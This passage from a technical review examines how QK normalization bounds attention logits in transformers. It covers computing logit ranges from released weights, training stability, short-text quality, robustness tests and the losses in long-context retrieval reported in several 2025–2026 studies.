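One number from the weights and the size of the table now determine a head's range. The range is about 77 percent wider for 200,000 keys than for 1,000. However, the design does not stop α from growing. When the team trained the regression models in BF16, which rounds more coarsely than FP16, the average coefficient in one layer reached about 30 times its FP16 value and predictions got worse. The team used FP16 for the first stage of those models.

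This growth does not happen in every run. Han and colleagues tracked the largest observed logit of a 400-million-parameter language model with QK normalization. It rose slowly and then levelled off, and they attribute the rise to the gains. Qu and colleagues also combined QK normalization, a different length scale and weight decay when they tested their remedy, so the test shows that the combination was stable but not which part was necessary.

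### Outlier heads in NCP-ArchPreview

With layerwise normalization, logits can also grow while every gain stays at 1. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 8.9 billion parameters that predicts groups of tokens as well as single ones. Its developers, led by Shanghai AI Lab, built it on OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter design and kept the layerwise normalization, but trained most of the weights with Muon.

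The attention logits grew persistently. A few heads developed much longer queries and keys than the rest, attention became highly concentrated, and the gradients eventually spiked. The model has 32 heads of dimension 128, so with unit gains the largest logit a head can reach is between 11.3, if all heads share the joined vectors' length equally, and 362, if one head has all of it. A head with a quarter of the total squared length for both queries and keys has 8 times its equal share and can reach logits of 91.

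The developers trained matched baselines with AdamW and Muon to find the cause. The Muon baseline showed the same instability, so the new prediction method was not responsible. Replacing layerwise with headwise normalization, with all other settings unchanged, stopped both the growth of the logits and the divergence between heads. The range formula explains this result. Under headwise normalization, each head is normalized separately, so its vectors cannot grow longer as another head's shrink, and only the gains can raise its range above 11.3.

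The developers attribute the problem to the combination of layerwise normalization with Muon, which computes a single update for the whole query or key matrix and so ties the heads' updates together. Moonshot changed the optimizer to address the same problem, training Kimi K3 with a version of Muon that treats each head separately.

NCP-ArchPreview's main runs nevertheless kept the layerwise form to keep the comparison with OLMo 3 fair. The main model completed training on 5.73 trillion tokens and outperformed OLMo 3 on average. An instability that a team can tolerate may still leave a model with a much wider range than necessary.

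### Computing a range from released weights

The gains of a released model are fixed, so anyone can compute the range of its attention logits without running it on text. The procedure for a model with RMS-normalized queries and keys is as follows.

1. Read the code to find where the normalization acts, how the model scales the dot product, and whether it adds anything to the logits afterwards.
2. Load the query and key gains of each layer. If the model stores them as differences from 1, add the 1 back.
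3. For headwise normalization, multiply the largest absolute query gain by the largest absolute key gain and by √d_h. If the code divides by something other than √d_h, adjust the result in proportion.
4. For layerwise normalization, use only the gains that belong to the head in question, and multiply by √(n_q · n_k) as well.
5. Add the largest position bias or other term that the model adds to the logits.

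Rotary encoding allows a slightly tighter bound because it mixes entries only within fixed pairs. It is enough to multiply the largest query gain in each pair by the largest key gain in that pair, then use the largest product.

*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) reports measured gains, though for small research models with 26 million parameters and heads of dimension 64. In four runs, all gains started at 1, which gives a range of 8. By the end, the average gain was between 0.85 and 1.07, but the largest gains had reached 1.6 to 2.2. The computed ranges had grown to between 20.5 and 36.9. In 50 other runs, the gains started at 2 and the final ranges were between 33 and 52.

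The formula behind these figures multiplies the query and key gains of the same entry, which is not quite safe for a model with rotary encoding. Squaring the largest gain in the whole model and multiplying by 8 is safe, and it raises the 36.9 only to 37.2 and leaves the upper figure of 52 unchanged. Using the average gain of the same run would have given 7.3, about a fifth of the valid range. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) calls 8 the nominal bound of headwise normalization, and the bounds from these trained gains are far higher.

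The table applies the procedure to the larger models, assuming that each divides by √d_h where it normalizes queries and keys. G_q and G_k are the largest query and key gains.

| Model | Device | Range for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Soft cap | 50 |
| Llama 4, layers with QK normalization | Headwise, no gains | √d_h |
| Gemma 3, Qwen 3 | Headwise, learned gains | √d_h · G_q · G_k |
| NCP-ArchPreview | Layerwise, learned gains | 362 · G_q · G_k |
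| Kumo Tabular | Headwise, one coefficient per head | 8 · α · ln n |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Normalized compressed vectors | Depends on spectral norms |
| Kimi K2 | QK-Clip during training | Depends on spectral norms |

A maximum observed on data, such as Qwen2.5's 4,800, is a lower bound on the model's true maximum, while a range computed from the weights gives an upper bound. If a developer published both, readers could see how much of the computed range the observed values cover.

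These ranges are valid but wide. A range of ±37 lets a logit move by up to 74, far more than the typical interval widths that Ataei measured on GPT-2, so a verifier would seldom reach the limits for small input changes.

Training logs also omit the minimum length of a query or key before normalization. Developers record logits, gradients and losses, but a certificate depends on this minimum as much as on the range, because normalization is steepest near zero. With headwise normalization, the weights alone do not guarantee that a query is nonzero. A matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 128 sends at least 3,968 independent directions to zero, and a normalized block input could point along any of them unless earlier layers prevent it.

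Layerwise normalization can do better here, despite its wider range. With 32 heads of dimension 128, the joined query has 4,096 entries and comes from a square matrix, which need not send any direction to zero. If the matrix's smallest singular value is 0.1 and the block inputs have an RMS size of 1, the joined query has an RMS size of at least 0.1. The normalization then magnifies changes at most 10 times, compared with 1,000 times near zero for ε = 10⁻⁶.

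## Controlled comparisons of stability, quality and long-context retrieval

Developers of large models usually change several things between training runs, so their records seldom show what a single technique contributed. Controlled comparisons, which train otherwise matched models with different techniques, show that limiting the logits makes training more stable and has little effect on how well language models handle short texts. On long texts, however, models with QK normalization do worse.

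### Stability at high learning rates

Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, causes the same instability in small models that occurs in large ones. Rybakov and colleagues trained a language model with 830 million parameters at six learning rates between 0.006 and 0.08. They then trained the most stable versions on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary rate of 0.0003 and measured their perplexity, a prediction error score for which lower is better.

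| Version | Highest rate that worked | Next rate, which failed | Perplexity at the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.006 | 0.008 | 11.19 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | – |
| σReparam | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Soft cap of 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 11.24 |
| QK normalization | 0.04 | 0.06 | 10.84 |
| QK normalization and soft cap | 0.06 | 0.08 | 11.00 |
| Queries, keys and values normalized, block inputs not | 0.06 | 0.08 | 10.85 |

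Adding a soft cap to QK normalization raised the highest workable learning rate by a factor of 1.5. The experiment tested only a few learning rates with one random seed, so the true factor could lie anywhere between 1 and 2. If the improvement is real, the normalization's learned gains must have grown considerably, because the cap hardly changes the logits when the gains are 1. Doubling the temperature helped least, perhaps because larger query and key norms can offset it.

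The soft cap and QK normalization made training equally stable, but only the versions with normalization improved perplexity by more than the 0.1 margin of error. Preventing instability and improving the finished model therefore seem to be separate effects.

Han and colleagues compared QK normalization with QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever an observed logit passes a threshold. They trained two 400-million-parameter models with latent attention on up to 100 billion tokens. The normalized model had lower training loss throughout and averaged 46.33 percent on eight tests, against 44.75 percent for the clipped model. Its largest logit also stayed lower, while the clipped model's hovered near the threshold of 100. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.02, the clipped model broke down at step 884, while the normalized model kept learning.

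Clipping can only correct logits that have already grown. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, therefore tried to limit how far a training step can move them. For small steps, a logit changes by about

Δs ≈ (Δq·k + q·Δk) / √d_h,

so the same change in a query moves the logit four times as far if the key is four times as long. Their method, QuacK, divides the learning rate of each head's query matrix by the factor by which its key matrix has grown since the start, and does the same for the key matrix. If the key matrix has quadrupled in size, the query matrix learns at a quarter of its original rate.

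Anson and Aitchison tested the method on models with about a billion parameters, at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. At the lowest rate, all methods performed about equally well. At the highest, QK-Clip was unstable again, while QuacK and QK normalization trained. QuacK ended slightly behind QK normalization in standard attention and ahead of QK-Clip in latent attention. Training was about 10 percent faster with QuacK than with QK normalization because QuacK needs no extra operations in the network. Giving the query and key weights a lower fixed learning rate was also stable but gave worse results. Each run lasted only 5,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, so slower-growing problems would not have shown up.

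Anson and Aitchison dismissed QK normalization for latent attention because it seemed to require the full keys, but Han and colleagues have since resolved that objection. QuacK offers little for certification because it limits how far a logit moves between training steps on the same input, while a certificate needs a limit on how far the logit moves between inputs. A model can therefore train stably without gaining any new bound on the range of its logits that a proof could use.

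Govindarajan and colleagues found that normalizing only the keys, as QUEST does, was enough to stabilize training in vision transformers. Under an older training recipe, Base and Large models crashed with ordinary attention but trained with either QUEST or QK normalization. The query lengths stayed under control with QUEST, although nothing limited them directly. Under a newer recipe with stronger data augmentation, ordinary attention also trained without crashing, even in a larger model. How much normalization contributes to stability therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

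### Quality on short texts and images

Tao and colleagues made the comparison that covers the widest range of model sizes. They trained language models with either ordinary attention, layerwise QK normalization or QK-MAP, their method for encoding vector length in periodic features. At each size, the three models used the same training data in the same order and the same random seed. Validation loss measures prediction error on held-out text, and accuracy is the average over eight multiple-choice tests.

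| Parameters | Loss, ordinary | Loss, QK normalization | Loss, QK-MAP | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, QK normalization | Accuracy, QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 37.75% | 39.91% | 39.26% |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 45.35% | 45.91% | 45.94% |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 50.24% | 49.61% | 49.73% |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 51.35% | 52.03% | 52.11% |
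| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 | 55.86% | 55.48% | 56.75% |

QK normalization clearly lowers the loss at the smallest model size but does not lower it at 760 million parameters or above. Accuracy is higher with QK normalization than with ordinary attention at some sizes and lower at others. At 7 billion parameters, the difference is 0.38 points, as much as three more correct answers on the smallest, 100-question test would add to the average.

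QK-MAP has the lowest loss at every size, but its lead shrinks from 0.12 to between 0.02 and 0.04 in the larger models. At 7 billion parameters it also had the highest accuracy at all 16 checkpoints that Tao and colleagues examined near the end of training. This rules out a lucky choice of checkpoint, but all the checkpoints come from the same run, so a lucky random start could still explain the result. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, so it is unclear whether the differences would persist after training of normal length.

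To judge such small differences, we need to know how much results vary by chance. Zhao, Lu and colleagues measured this in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), while testing 19 changes to a standard transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every model with the same recipe on 23 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Across three runs of the unmodified model with different random seeds, the average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

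QK normalization scored 0.5 points higher than the unmodified model. With three runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.015), but not after correcting for the 19 changes tested. In a single run at 3 billion parameters, QK normalization gained 1.4 points. The soft cap gained 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Scalable-Softmax, the length-dependent temperature that Nakanishi proposed. It lost 6 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training diverged at 3 billion. Nakanishi had found that it outperformed the ordinary softmax in a much smaller model. The results may differ because nobody tuned the shared recipe for Scalable-Softmax. The validation loss with Scalable-Softmax was only 3 percent above that of the unmodified model, so most of the damage would not have been visible from loss alone. This is another reason to read QK-MAP's small advantages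 in loss with caution.

QK normalization did slightly worse than ordinary attention in a small vision transformer that Govindarajan and colleagues trained on ImageNet. They trained the model three times with each kind of attention. The average accuracy was 72.6 percent with ordinary attention, 73.4 percent with QUEST, and between 71.6 and 72.5 percent with three versions of QK normalization. The best of these versions learned one scale per head, and the other two learned a gain for each entry of the queries and keys. In the Base and Large models, where ordinary attention crashed, QUEST did better than QK normalization by 0.7 and 2.4 points.

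QK normalization therefore has small effects on short inputs, some positive and some negative. These effects are much smaller than the loss of accuracy in the language models whose Lipschitz bound was forced down to 10.

### What the length of a key carries

Tao and colleagues tested whether trained models rely on the extra attention that long keys attract. In three models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths among 128 text sequences of 512 tokens, always between tokens at the same position. This changed which token had which key length, but kept every key's direction and the overall set of lengths.

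| What they exchanged | Ordinary attention | Layerwise QK normalization | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the joined query of all heads | 0.017 | 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Length of the joined key of all heads | 0.188 | 0.00012 | 0.194 |
| Length of each head's query separately | 0.176 | 0.102 | 0.018 |
| Length of each head's key separately | 0.769 | 0.628 | 0.330 |

The numbers are increases in loss. An increase of 0.188 raises perplexity by about 21 percent, so the model with ordinary attention uses key lengths to distinguish tokens. Query lengths, which set how sharply each token attends, matter much less in this test.

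Exchanging the lengths of the joined keys under QK normalization causes an increase of only 0.00012 because layerwise normalization gives nearly all of them the same length. This confirms that the joined length no longer carries the information, but it does not show that removing the information harms the model. The model with QK normalization had the lower validation loss at this size, so it must store whatever information it needs in some other way.

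The last row shows one of those ways. Layerwise normalization does not fix how a key's length is divided among the heads. Exchanging the lengths head by head raises the loss by 0.628, not far below the 0.769 increase for ordinary attention, so layerwise normalization preserves most of the information in the separate lengths. Headwise normalization with equal gains would remove that information too, but Tao and colleagues did not test it.

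Govindarajan and colleagues showed the loss more directly with a constructed task. They trained a single-layer transformer to find one unusual vector in a sequence and read an answer from it. The vector came from a different distribution than the others, so its length was one of the clues. In about half the training examples it also resembled a fixed pattern, which offered an unreliable shortcut. Across many learning rates and weight decay settings, QUEST learned the correct solution in 58 percent of runs and QK normalization in almost none. The task favours methods that preserve length, so it shows that length information can be essential, but not how often it is in real text.

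### Robustness to altered inputs

Several of these studies also altered the inputs and measured how much performance dropped. Govindarajan and colleagues attacked their small vision transformers with pixel changes chosen to cause errors.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, QUEST | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.50% | 73.33% | 0.83 |
| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 54.23% | 56.90% | 2.67 |
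| Repeated gradient attack (PGD) | 43.65% | 45.26% | 1.61 |
| Attack without gradients (SPSA) | 47.17% | 50.70% | 3.53 |
| Combination of four attacks (Auto) | 26.57% | 27.29% | 0.72 |

QUEST did better under every attack. But under the strongest one, its lead was no larger than on unaltered images, so results from the weaker attacks may overstate the improvement. The attack comparison did not include QK normalization, but on images with noise, blur and similar faults, its three versions had average errors of 56.4 to 58.1 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for ordinary attention and 55.0 percent for QUEST.

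When Tao and colleagues replaced a random 5 percent of the words in language models' input with "AAA", perplexity rose by 56 percent with ordinary attention, 59 percent with QK normalization or QUEST, and 60 percent with QK-MAP. QK-MAP still had the lowest perplexity because its perplexity was lowest to begin with. In a similar test by Govindarajan and colleagues, with models of 90 million parameters, perplexity rose by 91 to 93 percent with all four kinds of attention tested. Neither test suggests that limiting the logits made language models less sensitive to their input.

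None of these studies computed a Lipschitz bound or a certified radius. Their results are empirical, and a model that withstands the attacks tested may still fail on others. The results still weaken the hope that bounding logits makes models more robust as a side effect, and that a verifier could then prove this robustness.

### Retrieval from long texts

QK normalization most clearly hurts performance when models have to find information in long texts. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models at Cohere, one with QK normalization and one without. They trained each on 750 billion tokens and then on examples of up to 65,536 tokens. The two were nearly equal on short texts, with validation losses of 1.53 and 1.52 and scores of 48.2 and 48.6 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

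Cohere's researchers then hid a sentence, the "needle", in a text of 65,536 tokens and asked each model to retrieve it. The model without QK normalization scored 9.82 out of 10, and the model with it scored 7.93. They removed QK normalization from their next design.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, made a much larger comparison. Their collection, OlmPool, contains 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 140 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and then on another 10 billion in sequences of about 64,000. The data, their order and the learning-rate schedule were the same for all. The models differ in design choices that the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families have actually used, among them two kinds of normalization:

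- QK normalization, which is layerwise in most of the models;
- post-sublayer normalization, which normalizes the output of each block instead of its input.

The table shows scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks that includes retrieval, question answering and learning from examples. Its columns give the text length in thousands of tokens.

| Design | QK normalization | Post-sublayer normalization | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
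|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | No | No | 59.6 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 47.8 |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | No | 57.2 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | 58.4 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3 | No | No | 57.8 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | No | 59.4 | 55.5 | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | Yes | 58.2 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 39.6 |

At 32,000 tokens, removing both normalizations from the Olmo design raises the score by 6 points, and adding both to the Llama design lowers it by 3.8. These differences grow with length, from about 1 point for Olmo and none for Llama at 8,000 tokens to 7 and 9 points at 64,000.

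Chance could account for some of these differences. OlmPool contains four pairs of models that differ only in their random start, and the scores within each pair differ by 1.2 to 4.5 points at 32,000 tokens, so chance could explain the Llama result at that length. It is harder to explain by chance why the loss in score grows steadily with context length in both designs.

The effects of the two normalizations are hard to separate because every model with post-sublayer normalization but no QK normalization diverged within its first 140 billion training tokens. When normalization moves to the block's output, the inputs used to compute queries and keys no longer have a fixed size, so nothing limits the logits. We can therefore measure the effect of QK normalization alone, but we can measure the effect of post-sublayer normalization only in models that also have QK normalization.

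Bertsch and colleagues attribute most of the damage to QK normalization. This fits the Olmo design, where QK normalization alone lowers the score by 7.4 points at 32,000 tokens and adding post-sublayer normalization recovers about one. In the Llama design, QK normalization alone lowers the score by only 1 point at that length, and adding post-sublayer normalization lowers it by 3 more. At 64,000 tokens, however, QK normalization alone accounts for 6 of the 9 points lost in the Llama design.

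Bertsch and colleagues repeated the long-text training of three models with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens. All three improved with more tokens, but the gaps between them stayed about the same, and the worst model after 50 billion tokens still did worse than the Llama design after 1 billion. The difference also persisted between two designs that they trained on up to 2 trillion tokens before the long-text phase. A second method of extending the context lowered all scores but produced the same ranking.

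Developers who test models only on short texts can miss poor performance on long ones. Across OlmPool, the average of 16 short tests accounted for 17 percent of the variation in later HELMET scores, and training loss accounted for 29 percent. Models with fewer gradient spikes during training had a weak tendency to do worse on long texts, and QK normalization contributes to both the reduction in spikes and the worse performance.

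### Shared keys and sliding windows

Sharing key heads among query heads limits what attention can do, and so do sliding windows. In OlmPool's models with sliding windows, three of every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens.

The next table compares models with neither normalization to models with both, at 32,000 tokens. All were trained at 16-bit precision on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and QK normalization, where used, is layerwise. The last row averages two models in each column.

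| Attention | Key heads for 32 query heads | Neither normalization | Both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 32 | 54.4 | 48.7 | 5.7 |
| Full | 8 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 3.9 |
| Sliding windows | 32 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 6.2 |
| Sliding windows | 8 | 44.2 | 37.0 | 7.2 |

Sliding windows lower the score by about 1 point when every query head has its own key head, and by 8 to 12 points when the heads share keys. This happens with and without the normalizations, so the strongest interaction is between windows and shared keys. The two normalizations lower the score by 4 to 7 points in all four settings. Chance variation can reach 4.5 points, so the data do not show that shared keys or windows make this drop larger.

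The worst model in the collection, with a score of 29.9, combines shared keys, sliding windows, post-sublayer normalization and headwise QK normalization. The best model, which scored 56.4, uses neither type of normalization and no sliding windows, and only two query heads share each key head. Bertsch and colleagues found that the number of unfavourable choices in a model explained about two thirds of the variation in scores. A developer who wants QK normalization for its guaranteed range might therefore offset part of the drop in score by giving up windows or using more key heads, though this would take more memory.

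### Where the attention goes

Both studies of long texts found that models with QK normalization give less attention to the needle and to the first few tokens. Those first tokens often act as an attention sink, which receives attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that these models gave more of their attention to the irrelevant text around the needle. In OlmPool, models with a stronger sink did better on long texts.

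Accounts of how QK normalization affects attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues describe attention under QK normalization as flatter, which means higher entropy. Bertsch and colleagues cite this observation, but they say in the heading of the same passage that QK normalization lowers entropy in their own models and that high entropy is a good sign. They do not comment on the conflict.

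Yang and colleagues added up the attention on four segments of the text (the beginning, the needle, the end and everything else) and averaged over heads, while Bertsch and colleagues computed the entropy of individual heads. Because the two groups measured different things, their results can both be right, as an example with 1,000 tokens shows.

| Head | Attention on the first token | Attention on the rest | Entropy |
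|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50%, spread evenly over 999 tokens | 4.15 |
| B | 0% | 100%, spread evenly over 50 tokens | 3.91 |

Head B has no sink and puts twice as much attention on the rest of the text, as in the measurements by Yang and colleagues, yet its entropy is lower. Nobody has shown that this happens in the real models. The studies also differ in the form of QK normalization and in the amount of training. So far, the evidence supports the claim that QK normalization moves attention away from the needle and the sink, but not that it makes attention flatter.

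A strong attention sink may not be necessary for good retrieval. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Tao and colleagues, QK-MAP gave less attention to the first token than ordinary attention did, but distinguished relevant sentences from distractors more clearly. The contrast between the two was 0.338 with QK-MAP, 0.272 with ordinary attention and 0.238 with QK normalization. The texts had at most 600 tokens, so the result may not hold for long ones.

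### A range too small, or lost information

There are two main explanations for why normalization worsens retrieval on long texts. One is that it makes the logit range too small for a head to pick out one token among tens of thousands. The other is that it removes information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. The difference matters for certificates. If the small range is the cause, a tight limit on the logits directly conflicts with good retrieval, whereas lost information could perhaps be restored in another form without widening the range.

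The harm grows with context length, as we would expect from the ceiling on attention weights, and this supports the first explanation. With headwise normalization, unit gains and a head dimension of 128, a perfectly matching token among 65,536 gets about 56 percent of the attention if all other logits are 0. But raising the query and key gains to 1.08 each would increase that share to 90 percent, and training on 50 billion tokens of long text gives the model ample time to learn such a small change.

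The comparison between headwise and layerwise normalization also suggests that the loss in performance is not simply due to a lack of range. Layerwise normalization allows a range 32 times as wide as headwise normalization with 32 query heads and 32 key heads, and 16 times as wide with 8 key heads. If the range were the problem, layerwise models should avoid most of the loss, and their advantage should grow with length. But all the layerwise models in the tables above show the loss, and their advantage does not grow with length. In the one pair of OlmPool models that share a random initialization and differ only in the type of normalization, the layerwise model leads by 3.4 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.6 at 32,000, but trails by 2.3 at 64,000. Two looser comparisons favour layerwise normalization at every length, one of them by a wide margin, but in both its lead is smaller at 64,000 tokens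 than at 8,000.

Some direct evidence supports the second explanation. The exchange of lengths showed that models with ordinary attention use key lengths, and methods that preserve length information did better than QK normalization on images and in the contrast test. The explanation also accounts for why larger gains do not solve the problem. All tokens share the gains, so raising them to sharpen retrieval also sharpens attention for every token that needs to gather information broadly.

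The lost-information explanation also has gaps. Layerwise normalization preserves most of the information in the separate heads' lengths, yet it reduces performance about as much as headwise normalization in the closest comparison. Nobody has tested QUEST or QK-MAP on texts of tens of thousands of tokens, where the loss in performance appears. Lost information is still the more plausible of the two explanations, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from short inputs.

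An experiment could separate the effect of the limited logit range from that of losing vector lengths by capping the length of queries and keys instead of fixing it. The model would shorten any query or key longer than √d_h to that length and leave the rest unchanged. The range would still be √d_h, as in headwise normalization with unit gains, but shorter vectors would keep the information in their lengths. If retrieval recovered, the range could not have been the cause. Capping would also suit certificates better than QK normalization, because it never moves two vectors further apart, whereas normalization can magnify small changes near zero a thousandfold. It is an open question whether a model would train as stably with capping.
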